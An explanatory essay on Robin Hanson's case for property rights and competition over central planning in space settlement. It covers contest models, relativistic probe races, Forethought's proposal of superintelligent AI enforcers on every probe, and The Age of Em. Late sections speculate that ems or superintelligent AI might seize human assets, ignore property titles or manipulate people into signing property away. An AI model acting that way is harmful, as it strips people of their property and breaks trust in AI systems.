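# Robin Hanson's case for competition and property over planned cosmic allocation

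## The dispute over who should control the resources of space

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has written since the 1990s about how humanity's distant descendants might spread through space. His biographical page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists early work on prediction markets, where traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He coined the phrase "the Great Filter" for the obstacles between dead matter and a civilization that expands across the stars.

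Nobody owns other stars at present. Hanson calls them the cosmic commons, the resources of space that go to whoever arrives first. If people, their descendants or AI systems become able to settle them, who decides what happens to the stars?

The decision about who should control the resources of space may have to be made early. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson reasons that a government near Earth could hold settlers to common rules only while its economy was still growing or innovating fast. Anyone who broke away in that period would face a later expedition that was richer and better equipped. Once growth slowed and enough settlers had moved far enough out, threats and rewards from the centre would reach the frontier too late to influence them.

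### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is an open race, in which nobody holds title to a star before reaching it and whoever lands first keeps it. Hanson's best-known paper on settlement, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), describes such a race. He calls a place rich in resources, such as a star, an "oasis", and the probe that settlers send there a "seed". He leaves out titles because he finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty oasis against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

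A second possibility is private titles. A property right is an enforceable claim to a resource, which its holder can use, sell or pass on. If many owners held such claims to different stars, a settler who reached somebody else's star would have to buy it, rent it or move on. *Space Development Property Rights Legal Considerations*, from the Foresight Institute, gives the usual economic case that owners take care of what they own and that ownership helps to move materials toward their most valuable use. It also notes that somebody has to monitor the property and enforce the claims. Its examples of scarce places are relatively close to Earth (geosynchronous orbit, resource-rich asteroids), and it suggests that courts on Earth could enforce titles as long as the space economy stays tied to Earth. A colony several light-years away would not have that tie.

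Whether private titles need a government is disputed. No sovereign defines or enforces property rights in space, but the economists Salter and Leeson (2014) argue in *Celestial Anarchy* that owners can manage without one. In the passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Property Rights in Space* (2014), they argue that private property rights already survive in places where no sovereign endorses them, and that private parties could enforce such rights in space too. Their subject is space commerce, though, where the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, and their argument is harder to apply to settlers who will never meet again.

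The remaining arrangement is a central plan, in which one authority allocates the stars after humanity has deliberated about what it wants from them. The closest proposal in the literature is the long reflection, a period of centuries or more in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps such as settling space. The idea is associated with effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates of the period's length that range from "centuries (or more)", from the philosopher Toby Ord, to perhaps a million years, from the philosopher William MacAskill. Ord would have humanity first reduce the risk of extinction and comparable disasters and keep it low, then reflect, and only then act on a large scale.

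The proposal stems from a worry about value lock-in, a point after which the values that steer a civilization stop changing. MacAskill wants humanity to make as much moral progress as it can before any such point, since a mistake that survives until then may never be corrected. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, makes a more modest case. It argues that decisions of cosmic size deserve a delay, and that there is something to gain by waiting for superintelligent AI because it would probably help people make them well.

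Ord stops short of proposing a full central plan. In a passage that Hanson reproduces on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Ord guesses that the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints would protect humanity better than a single point of control, which might permanently lock in bad values. Hanson doubts that such light constraints could prevent irreversible change for centuries. So the two disagree about how much central power a long reflection would require, as well as about whether to have one.

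Hanson prefers private titles to a central plan. The best evidence is his 2009 Overcoming Bias post, *Prefer Law to Values*, although it is about robots rather than space. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He thinks few would compare surveys of people's values in each country. They would look for a place with people they already knew and liked, where their skills were in demand, goods were cheap, and the law kept theft and violence in check. He applies the same test to future machines far more capable than people. If the machines respect human property and keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, he argues, humans can live on what they own, much as retired people do, whatever the machines' values.

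Hanson draws a similar comparison in *Chalmers Reply #2*, also on Overcoming Bias. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which AI systems provably keep certain benign values and build only successors that keep them too. Hanson thinks that even attempting such a proof would require strict and intrusive controls. He considers it easier and safer to enforce contracts in which an older generation pays a younger one to preserve specific loyalties, and he says there are many successful examples in history.

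Neither post discusses dividing up the galaxy, so Hanson's preference on that has to be inferred from what he says about law, contracts and central power. That preference also fits poorly with his doubt, in 1998, that anyone could enforce titles to empty stars.

### What a race costs

Economists use a standard model to measure the waste in an open race. It goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, not Hanson, and Corchón's *The theory of contests* describes it and its later variants. In this literature, a contest is a situation in which people fight over property rights instead of trading them.

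Suppose several equal rivals race for a prize worth 100, such as an unclaimed star. Each decides how much to spend on faster ships, and nobody gets the money back. A rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If nobody spends anything, they all have the same chance, but that cannot last because any rival could then win the whole prize by spending a penny.

With two rivals, spending settles at 25 each. Suppose your opponent spends 25. If you spend 10, you win with probability 10/35, which is worth about 29, for an expected gain of about 19. If you spend 40, your chance rises to 40/65, worth about 62, for an expected gain of about 22. If you also spend 25, you have an even chance, worth 50, for an expected gain of 25. Any other amount would gain you less, and the same is true for your opponent, so neither of you has a reason to change.

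For n rivals the same reasoning gives spending of 100(n−1)/n² each and 100(n−1)/n in total.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two rivals competing for a prize use up resources worth half its value, and ten use up nine tenths. As the number of rivals grows, each uses less, but the total approaches the full value of the prize. If the prize is worth 100, each of ten rivals can expect a net gain of 1 from the race, compared with 10 if they drew lots instead.

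These figures depend on how the model is set up. It assumes that a rival's odds against the others rise in direct proportion to its spending. Corchón also gives a version in which extra spending brings less advantage, which reduces the waste. If the odds follow the square root of spending, ten rivals waste 45 in total. The number of rivals need not be fixed either. If each could earn 4 elsewhere, entry would stop at five rivals.

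Whether rivals gain from calling off a contest also depends partly on how equal they are. Equal rivals all gain. But in a contest between two, a rival who values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as the other expects more from the contest than from a coin toss, and would have no reason to agree to one. Some contests also produce something useful, such as research findings or a fast ship that can still fly after losing a race, so they are not pure waste.

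Rivals who settle titles before anyone departs avoid spending resources on a race, but enforcing the titles uses up some of what they save. With ten rivals, the group is better off as long as enforcement takes less than 90. A central plan avoids the race too, but it also needs enforcement, because somebody has to stop those who would leave early. It also stakes the whole prize on one decision-maker, and if that decision-maker chooses badly, no other owner holds a share to use differently. Under either arrangement, the rivals may simply fight earlier, over the negotiation that hands out the titles or the process that appoints the planner. Corchón's examples of contests include lawsuits and lobbying.

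### Forecasts and recommendations

Hanson's settlers plan, as Tullock's rivals do, but a selection effect drives his account of the frontier. The strategies that spread fastest tend to dominate a population, whatever anyone intended. Suppose half of the first settlers stay a thousand years at each star before sending out new seeds, and the other half stay a hundred. If their descendants keep the same habits and are otherwise alike, then after enough generations everyone at the frontier will descend from the half that moved on sooner, though the slower settlers may be content where they are.

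*Burning the Cosmic Commons* uses this effect to predict how settlers would behave in a race without property titles. The forecast depends on enough variety among settlers, enough independence between colonies and enough time. One of the paper's main purposes is to help astronomers who search for alien civilizations decide what to look for. Its title does not make the predicted outcome sound appealing.

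The 2008 essay restates the model without the mathematics and looks a million years ahead. Hanson sees at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. That is a bold claim about so distant a date, but it is far from a prediction that things will turn out this way. He ends by saying that he is neither praising this future to make it more likely nor criticising it to make it less likely. He writes that whether he would welcome it depends on "the other realistic options on the table."

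In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applies the same attitude to a much nearer period. An em, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would and can be copied. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap to make, then uses standard results from economics, physics and other fields to work out what their world would be like. He mostly assumes, rather than derives, competitive markets with little regulation. He chose his assumptions because they seemed most likely or because they kept the analysis simple, so the book's picture of fierce competition is not evidence in favour of competition.

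Hanson does not expect to be right in every detail. He puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, as the interviewer Andy Fitch reminds him in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. Even the line on the book's website that sounds most like praise, that to most ems "it seems good to be an em", is a prediction about what ems would think of their own lives.

The work on aliens is also a forecast. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) build a statistical model of grabby civilizations, which expand fast, visibly change the regions they reach and stop other civilizations from arising there. They use the model to estimate how common such civilizations are and when humanity might meet one. They do not urge anyone to become grabby, and remark that it is possible, "and perhaps even desirable",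 that our descendants never do.

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects that a strong world government will form within a few centuries and be tempted to ban distant colonies or control them tightly. Independent colonies could undo its policies on population and economic competition, and allow unchecked value drift, the gradual, unchosen change in what descendants care about. The government would have a motive to be strict because a single group that escaped and kept expanding could cancel every earlier success at holding people back. People who want to leave would oppose these restrictions. Hanson offers the conflict as material for storytellers and does not say which side should win.

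He does take a side in two other posts. In October 2021 he called the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea", mainly because he thinks it would require a world government. In his 2022 Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and warned that central powers strong enough to protect a long reflection might themselves freeze a civilization's values.

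The review is friendlier than the earlier post. Hanson agrees with most of the book, supports its call for more experiments with policies and institutions, and concedes that more deliberation would probably do no harm. But he objects to the power to regulate competition and change during that deliberation.

Hanson's case against central control rests partly on a prediction. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulation than under competition, and someone could dispute that guess while sharing his dislike of central power. Someone could also accept his 1998 model in full but reject his advice. They might dislike what the model predicts and conclude that humanity needs a central authority before the first colonizing seed leaves.

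## A race to settle space when nobody owns it

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* is an unpublished working paper, but people who write about settling space still argue with it. Besides the lack of property titles, Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that technology has stopped improving. He finds the latter plausible for a civilization that knows the laws of physics well and has tried most possible designs. He also assumes that colonists want different things, that each colony is free to act on its own wishes, and that all oases are equally good, though he relaxes this last assumption near the end. Finally, he assumes that a seed can land only once, so it fails if it picks an oasis that somebody else already holds.

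### How fast the frontier moves

Hanson scores a strategy by the number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver alive to the next region of space. He calls this number G:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C(v,h) A(bx))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Distance a seed flies from one oasis to the next |
| v | Speed of the seed in flight |
| T | Time from one landing to the next, a full generation |
| T − x/v | The part of that generation that is not spent in flight |
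| R | Resources the colony has by the end of its stay, after paying for a launch site |
| h | Hardness of a seed, its ability to survive the trip |
| C | Cost of launching one more seed, which depends on speed and hardness |
| b | A factor that sets how quickly flight destroys seeds, which also depends on speed and hardness |
| A | Number of seeds that must set out for one, on average, to survive |

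R is the colony's budget. Dividing it by C gives the number of seeds the colony can launch, and dividing again by A gives the number that survive. If a colony can launch 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, G is 2.

At the front, every surviving seed finds an open oasis. Suppose the colony with 1,000 seeds has been doubling its resources every ten years. It could have left ten years sooner with 500 seeds and still expected one survivor. Descendants who did this every generation would cover the same distance in less time and pull ahead of those who waited. Any lineage with a G above 1 can move faster by leaving sooner or flying farther, while a lineage with a G below 1 dies out. The speed of the frontier is therefore the largest value of x/T for which G is at least 1. At that speed G is normally exactly 1, so however many seeds an oasis launches, on average only one founds a new colony.

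Because so many seeds are lost in flight, tougher seeds help a great deal. Hanson's reference case is constant mortality, the same risk of destruction in every light-year. If half the remaining seeds die in each of a journey's 40 equal stretches, A is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. If a tougher design halves the mortality rate, the number of seeds halves only once every two stretches, or 20 times in all, and A falls to 2²⁰, or about a million. Halving the rate again reduces A to 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

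Each halving turns A into its square root. A trillion plain seeds are therefore worth as much as a million seeds that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating. A colony with enough resources for a trillion plain seeds would be willing to spend up to a million times as much on a seed that was twice as penetrating as on a plain one.

Hanson assumes constant mortality for convenience and does not take it literally. He also assumes that colonists are indifferent to risk. He points out that the two assumptions together absurdly imply that no seed behind the front would ever land, because each would do better to fly on past the crowd.

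### What the fire leaves

Bad luck and small delays push most lineages behind the front. If their descendants keep the preferences that won the race, they spend their resources on catching up instead of building lasting civilizations. They stay longer at each oasis and accept poorer ones as the good ones fill up, but they skip any oasis where growth would be too slow to be worth their time.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire. The kindling is whatever supports rapid growth, and the colonists turn most of it into "charcoal and ash". The slow-burning trunks are resources that yield returns too slowly to help colonists in a hurry, so the fire leaves them mostly untouched. They may include most starlight and most of the mass of stars, since collecting either could take enormous engineering projects. A few saplings also survive as oases that no seed ever reached, and Hanson suggests that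 our solar system could be one. The paper's title is misleading about how much burns, since the model predicts large quiet regions that still hold vast unused resources.

Hanson says that perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis is that it neglects slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who could live on what the first wave ignored. He calculates that a second wave from the same origin, moving at less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed, would reach less than half the volume the first wave does.

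Another gap is cooperation. On a mailing list in 1998, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between large regions, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that the interiors probably would not stay untouched for very long, though it would take a model to be sure. By 2008 he had moved some way toward Dai's idea. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes "threads" of colonists who cooperate along a path through space, keep outsiders off it and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. They suffer from crowding only at the thread's surface.

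### The colonists who stay behind

In the 2008 essay, Hanson argues that people near Earth could prevent the race only while their economy was still growing or innovating fast. After that, settlers who were far enough away could dodge even long-range weapons by moving unpredictably. That period of fast growth might be brief. Hanson thinks the economy could switch within this century to doubling every two weeks. At that rate it would grow about 67-million-fold in a year, which no economy confined to one solar system could sustain for long.

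The 1998 picture changes more for the period after the colonization front has passed. Hanson now notes that a lineage can occasionally leave a few colonists behind with a little capital and still keep up with the leaders, because selection works only weakly against that habit. Those colonists could develop their own oasis and then send seeds to abandoned ones nearby, filling a region that had looked dead. Invaders would find it hard to push the settlers out, since Hanson assumes that crossing space to conquer even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than the oasis is worth.

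Ownership of most settled space is then nearly accidental, because it depends on the strategies for staying behind that the leading colonists happened to carry with them. Hanson calls these strategies "somewhat arbitrary". This is part of his forecast, which he gives modest odds and neither praises nor condemns.

If the outcome is that arbitrary, a group could plan for it. A civilization that wanted its stars to hold rich and happy lives could race as hard as anyone and instruct each seed to start building such lives once an oasis had fallen too far behind the front to affect the race. The instructions would add very little to the data a seed must already carry. If they slowed the seeds by one part in a trillion, those seeds would trail by a hundredth of a light-year after a journey of ten billion light-years, which is less than the trip's ordinary randomness. The expansion of the universe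 limits how far anyone can go, so the race would end before such a small handicap could matter. Seeds could also compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which would make their goals far more stable than genes.

This plan takes patience, because a lineage that stops to build too early falls behind one that waits. It also doesn't prevent the waste, since patient lineages burn as many resources along the way as everyone else.

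### How much a race would waste

Hanson did not estimate in either 1998 or 2008 what share of a region's resources the race would consume. It could be tiny. A star like the Sun shines for roughly ten billion years, so a colony that captured all of its light for a thousand years before moving on would use about one ten-millionth of its lifetime output. But if colonists could turn matter directly into energy, they could use far more in the same time.

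*Burning the Cosmic Commons* does not set a price on speed near the speed of light, but relativity does. These are the figures for a journey of a million light-years, with c standing for the speed of light and the energy given as a multiple of what the probe's own mass would yield if converted entirely:

| Speed | Travel time in years | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1,111,111 | 1.3 |
| 0.99c | 1,010,101 | 6.1 |
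| 0.999c | 1,001,001 | 21.4 |
| 0.9999c | 1,000,100 | 69.7 |

Over a distance of one million light-years, a probe at 0.999c arrives about 9,100 years before one at 0.99c but needs about 3.5 times the kinetic energy per unit of mass. Going to 0.9999c more than triples the energy again and saves only about 900 more years.

Even with diminishing returns, rivals may use a lot of resources to arrive one year earlier if the first to land takes everything. A one-year lead would then win as much as a thousand-year lead.

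A forum post, *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization*, expects them to do so. It imagines probes that gather matter and build copies of themselves as they fly. To use stationary matter, a probe has to bring some of it up to its own speed, which means throwing the rest backward. The faster the probe, the more matter it needs for the same usable energy. The author concludes that a large share of reachable resources, perhaps most, would be burned as rocket fuel, but does not calculate the share. A commenter replies that a probe flying straight at 0.99c would beat one at 0.999c that had to swerve from star to star. At those speeds, this is true once the detours add about 1 percent to the route.

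Anders Sandberg, who was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked through the physics in more detail in *Space races* (2018). He assumes colonists can convert mass freely into energy, which should favour waste, but still finds little of it. In his model, a group makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The launch uses up γ − 1 times the mass of the probes, where γ is the ratio of a moving object's total energy to its energy at rest. This gives f(γ − 1) = 1 − f, which simplifies to γ = 1/f. A group that puts half its mass into probes gets a γ of 2, which corresponds to a speed of about 0.87c.

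Sandberg then supposes that the group wants to reach every destination in a huge sphere at the same moment, with the farthest probes travelling close to the speed of light. This works if f is about 0.27, which gives an average γ of about 3.7. The mass of one solar system would then provide more than five million kilograms of probes for each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. Some of that mass would have to be fuel for stopping. With a perfect rocket, a probe at a γ of 2 must weigh at least 3.7 times as much as its payload, and at a γ of 10 about 20 times as much.

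Extra fuel also stops helping at some point, because a fast probe hits gas and dust with enormous force. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, a speed between 0.99c and 0.999c. A long thin probe could go faster. A single solar system has enough fuel for a γ of 2, and even for a γ of 100 million, the group would have to harvest a region only 464 times as wide. It would therefore need at most about 100 million solar systems, a negligible part of 10²².

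When two groups race in the open, the richer one wins by sending the same probes to the same places at higher speed. The poorer group can still win through surprise or by taking a detour to gather resources. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources heads straight for a star 200 light-years away at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival can reach only 0.55c and would need 361 years. If the rival first collects resources from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years. It wins only if it spends between 7 and 40 years collecting.

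Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources, with one important exception. Once both sides have reached top speed, each can still improve its odds by launching more probes, which can use up any amount of resources. This is again a Tullock contest, in which two groups that each owned half a galaxy and raced for another whole one would each spend half of what they had. Sandberg also warns against spending resources early for any purpose, because the universe will be far colder in the distant future and the same energy could then accomplish 10³⁰ times as much.

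Much of the disagreement with Hanson is about how far colonists travel between stops. In Hanson's model, colonists at each oasis use its resources to reach the next few, so resources are burned everywhere the front goes. In Sandberg's, a small region launches probes at nearly everything, and most stars' resources are never used for travel. But Sandberg's own detour example suggests that racers would stop to refuel at least some of the time. Even so, speed alone seems to use too few resources to ruin the commons. A large enough number of probes might ruin it, but neither Hanson nor Sandberg estimates how many rivals would launch.

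### Enforcing titles at a distance

Secure titles to the stars would remove the reason to race. Hanson doubted in 1998 that anyone could enforce them, and his later essay makes enforcement look even harder. If a squatter lands at an empty star you own 100 light-years away, the news takes 100 years to reach you, and a fleet sent at 0.99c takes another 101 years to arrive. By then the squatter has had two centuries to build defences, and on Hanson's assumptions even a moderately developed oasis would take too many resources to conquer. The advantage of defence protects whoever occupies the star, whether or not they hold the title. Anyone who defends private property on a cosmic scale has to explain how an owner could keep an unsettled star.

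*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes one way to police squatters. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short universal code. The AI would stay stronger than anyone in the colony that grew from the probe, and it would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property. Forethought traces the idea to several earlier writers.

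The enforcer would stop colonists from seizing others' resources and from breaking any agreed rules against wasteful racing. It would also stop them from creating suffering on an astronomical scale or setting off a disaster that could spread to other stars. Forethought's example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy all particles in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

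People in different star systems could also ask the enforcers to guarantee a contract. Without the enforcers, someone on Earth might honor a deal with someone in the Andromeda galaxy for two million years before learning that the other side had cheated from the start.

The enforcers have to leave with the first dangerous probes, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower enforcers that came later. Forethought also wants them to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, over all colonies and the whole future, is well below one. In a galaxy with ten billion settled stars, each star's chance of ever having a failure would need to be well below one in ten billion.

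Forethought acknowledges the drawbacks. The code would be a form of lock-in. It could permanently end moral and social progress if it is too broad or too hard to change, but people will find ways around it if it is too narrow or too easy to change. Identical enforcers would share every bug, so one flaw could endanger all the colonies at once. Different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was defective, and one rogue system might be enough for a catastrophe. The surveillance would also be extensive and might have to cover every large industrial facility in every star system.

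Forethought suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but then nobody would police suffering. It would probably oppose the scheme unless designers could strongly guarantee that the enforcers would keep to the narrow code.

Under the proposal, people could own stars they had never visited, but only if a single code bound everyone who left. Before the race began, some authority would have to set that code and be able to stop departures, which is awkward for someone who wants private titles instead of a central plan.

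## Competition under property law in The Age of Em

*The Age of Em* shows how Hanson expects private property to work once humans are no longer the strongest party. Distance makes titles to the stars hard to enforce, but it hardly matters in the book because ems crowd into a few dense cities on Earth, with courts and police close at hand. Most ems think so fast that any physical journey would seem endless, so they have little interest in space.

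### Why wages fall

Factories can produce ems as fast as they produce computers. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson says that ems would first take human jobs because they were cheaper, and their numbers would then grow until wages fell close to subsistence. For an em, subsistence means the cost of hardware rental, energy and cooling.

Suppose it costs $100 a year to run an em, and a programmer's work earns $300. One more copy of a willing programmer brings in $200 a year more than it costs, so people keep making copies. The copies compete for the same work, which lowers the wage until making another is no longer profitable. Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the running cost. He thinks this would happen by the time 1,000 scanned humans were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful adjustments to em minds.

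The same competition determines whom employers copy. If one programmer does 10 percent more work than another on the same hardware, an employer gains by filling every post with copies of the better one. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016) describes a population in the trillions within a few years of the first ems. If 1,000 clans supplied a trillion workers, the average clan would have a billion members, and nearly everyone else alive today would have no working copies.

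The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Hanson estimates that an em economy would double every few weeks. Today, extra machines are of limited use without extra people to work with them, but an em economy could build workers as fast as machines. Hanson bases his estimate partly on the roughly one to three months that factories now take to produce their own mass in similar machines, and partly on the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. The evidence is thin, since there have been only two such jumps, and a factory can copy itself in a month only if its materials and energy arrive that fast too.

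AI systems not copied from human brains have arrived before ems, although Hanson expected such systems to be less than halfway to human ability when ems appeared. His reasoning about wages and growth still applies, because it requires only workers that firms can copy cheaply, but his predictions about ems' marriages, religion and clan loyalty depend on ems having human minds. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thought the difference between ems and other AI would be modest in practice, because employers would choose robot-like people to emulate.

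### What humans live on

Humans earn no wages in this economy and live on what they own. Hanson expects their total wealth to rise fast while their share of the world's wealth falls. Suppose humans own everything at the start, and their assets double every two months while the economy doubles every month. After a year they are 64 times richer, but the economy is 4,096 times larger, so they own less than 2 percent of it. In another Econlib (2016) post, Caplan calls it bizarre to describe people in such a comfortable retirement as "marginalized".

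Someone who owns only their ability to work is much worse off. Hanson advises people to move their assets away from wages before ems arrive, but many have no assets to move. Public help might not reach them either. In *Em Redistribution*, a post written as he finished the book, Hanson notes that governments today mostly try to even out income between families within a nation. If an em city treated humans and ems alike under such a system, money would flow from humans to ems, because a typical em is financially poorer than the poorest human. If officials allowed for the lower cost of keeping an em alive, Hanson thinks they might encourage people who needed help to become ems, or even require it.

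For everyone else, the forecast depends on ems respecting humans' property titles. A typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so a human who holds shares for one year needs them to survive about a thousand years of em politics. No stock exchange on Earth has lasted half that long. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of human time, and he accepts that upheavals in em civilization would limit how long slow-running people live.

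### Why ems might respect human titles

Hanson's 2009 Overcoming Bias post on law and values was partly a response to a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson considered shared law more important, but he allowed that values matter a little. For example, you might prefer robots that don't crowd your favourite hiking trails, and if newcomers can vote, you might worry that they will overturn the laws that protect you.

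While humans and machines still work together, each side has a practical reason to keep the peace. In the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Humans and AI systems could then make many small deals, and the expected gains from future deals would make peace the better strategy for both.

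Suppose an AI system could seize human assets worth 100, but would then lose trade worth 10 a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that trade is worth 200 today, so the AI would lose more than it gained. If humans could offer only 2 a year, the trade would be worth 40 and theft would be profitable. Once humans have few skills to offer, Hanson needs another reason for AI systems to leave them alone.

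His other reason is that ems would use the same law among themselves. In Alexander's account of the book, rich ems hesitate to confiscate human property because theirs might be next. Retired ems have even more reason to object, since they live slowly on their savings, as humans do. If a city took the assets of everyone who had stopped working, working ems would expect to lose their own when they retired. Ems would also gain little from robbing humans, because humans own a shrinking share of the wealth.

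Property law won't protect humans if ems can rob them without making other ems fear for their own property. A law that took property only from biological humans, for example, would leave every em safe. The Spanish conquerors of Mexico took the Aztecs' gold while keeping their own property law. Retired ems make it harder to single out humans, which is probably Hanson's best reason for hope. An economy run by AI systems that firms replace rather than retire would have no retirees to take the humans' side.

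*Might law save us from uncaring AI* tests Hanson's reliance on law in a similar way. It models order as a large coalition ready to crush anyone who tries to dominate the weak. The weak are safe as long as most of the coalition, weighted by power, stays committed. That commitment should outlast humans if it comes from features that any institution or agent would share, but it might instead come from human traits such as empathy and conformism. Ems would inherit those traits from the people they were copied from, but other kinds of AI might lack them.

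### Whether the lives are worth having

Even if property were secure, competition might destroy what makes life valuable. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) imagines uploaded minds, much like ems, that start to outsource their own abilities. They rent a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and finally one to make their personal decisions. Minds that still do everything themselves are outcompeted by these more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and complex economy in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario the workers stay conscious, but humour, love and play disappear because non-stop, repetitive work is more productive.

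Bostrom considers whether play might survive as a way to show off. A peacock's tail signals fitness because only a fit bird can sustain it, and art or wit may advertise human abilities in the same way. But an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide the same information using fewer resources, and uploads do not need to attract mates to reproduce.

He does not predict either outcome. He claims that if competition leads there by default, only a "singleton" could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the top, which could change the rules that determine which kinds of mind prosper. Bostrom adds in *What is a Singleton?* that it need not be a world government or behave like a rigid bureaucracy, as long as it can solve global coordination problems.

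In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Econlib quotes, Hanson says he looks first for what is likely "if no special effort is made to avoid it". He agrees that strong global coordination could limit copying and keep wages up, but thinks the surveillance it needs would be hard to manage.

Secure property rights might preserve some worthwhile lives among the drudgery, even without a singleton. Bostrom points out that minds which enjoy life could be outcompeted without dying out. Their numbers might stay the same while their share of the population and its wealth kept falling, as Hanson expects for humans. Bostrom questions whether such minds could hold off their competitors in the long run, which again depends on whether property law lasts.

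Alexander's review illustrates the worry with a car battery company. It replaces its workers with robots, and its inventor and chief executive with software. Eventually its customers are other automated companies and its investors are automated banks. The economy keeps growing, but no person benefits. He sees ems as a step in this direction because employers could alter the ems' minds. They might keep ems on permanent stimulants without the bodily side effects, or control their sense of reward, which he considers worse than slavery.

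Alexander concedes that most ems would be safe and content, and that their world would be hard to object to on utilitarian grounds. But he notes that people in *Brave New World* are safe and well fed too. He asks whether someone can admit that their values are "provincial and arbitrary" and still defend them no matter what.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander seems to find value only in leisure, even though Alexander has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and also writes long essays. Many of the people we most admire are workaholics. Hanson also doubts that competition would remove everything from minds except the capacity for work. Breaks make workers more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love can help people form and keep useful relationships. These traits evolved because they were useful, so he thinks it makes more sense to repair and reuse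 them than to start again.

This is a good answer for the early em era, but Hanson says he can offer no long-term assurances. He assumes in the book that nobody understands brains well enough to reorganise ems beyond a limited set of adjustments, and Bostrom's outsourcing becomes possible once somebody does. The answer is also weaker for AI systems that have no evolved mind to repair.

Hanson's broader defence is that ems are no stranger to us than we would seem to our ancestors. He thinks habits and attitudes change more through adaptation to new conditions than through moral progress. He asks readers to try to see the em world as its residents would before disowning it, just as parents should try to see their children's point of view before disowning them. He grants that readers who still reject the em world may be staying true to their core values.

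Alexander agrees that our ancestors would have been horrified by us. Neither their horror nor our approval of ourselves shows whether we turned out well. The contentment of ems is likewise weak evidence that they turned out well, because employers would mostly copy people who liked the work.

### Who would own the galaxies

By 2026, the debate had shifted from ems and savings to superintelligent AI and the ownership of galaxies. Some commentators expect that shares in AI companies will one day buy whole galaxies. Sceptics reply that a property title is only an entry in a record unless somebody strong enough enforces it. A superintelligent AI could ignore the record, or obey the law and persuade people to sign their property away. Even if many such systems respected one another's claims, they might not respect those of humans.

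A standard model from evolutionary biology shows how respect for ownership can arise without a ruler. Two animals compete for a territory worth 40 points, and the loser of a fight loses 60 points. If both always fight, each has an even chance of winning, so each loses 10 points on average. Suppose instead that each fights for territory it already holds and gives way when it is the intruder. If each is the owner half the time, each gains 20 points on average.

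An animal that always fights does worse against animals that follow this rule than they do against each other. It gains 40 when it is the owner but loses 10 on average when it intrudes, so it averages 15 overall. The rule is stable only because the animals are evenly matched. An intruder that always won unhurt would gain 40 every time and have no reason to respect ownership. AI systems of similar strength might therefore respect one another's property but still take ours.

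A benevolent AI might not preserve people's property titles either. If it cared about everyone's welfare, it would have little reason to keep whatever distribution of wealth existed when its makers built it. Titles seem safest with an AI trained to obey the law, as a good employee might be expected to, but owners would then depend on whoever could rewrite its instructions.

Other critics accept that titles might survive but object to basing them on present wealth. If people can trade shares and houses for claims to space, one decade's distribution of wealth could permanently decide who owns the cosmos. Someone with a thousand galaxies would have roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as someone with one, and that energy might lengthen their life even after bigger mansions had stopped improving it. People who expect a final division also have a reason to acquire as much as they can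 beforehand and to resist safety measures that might delay their reward.

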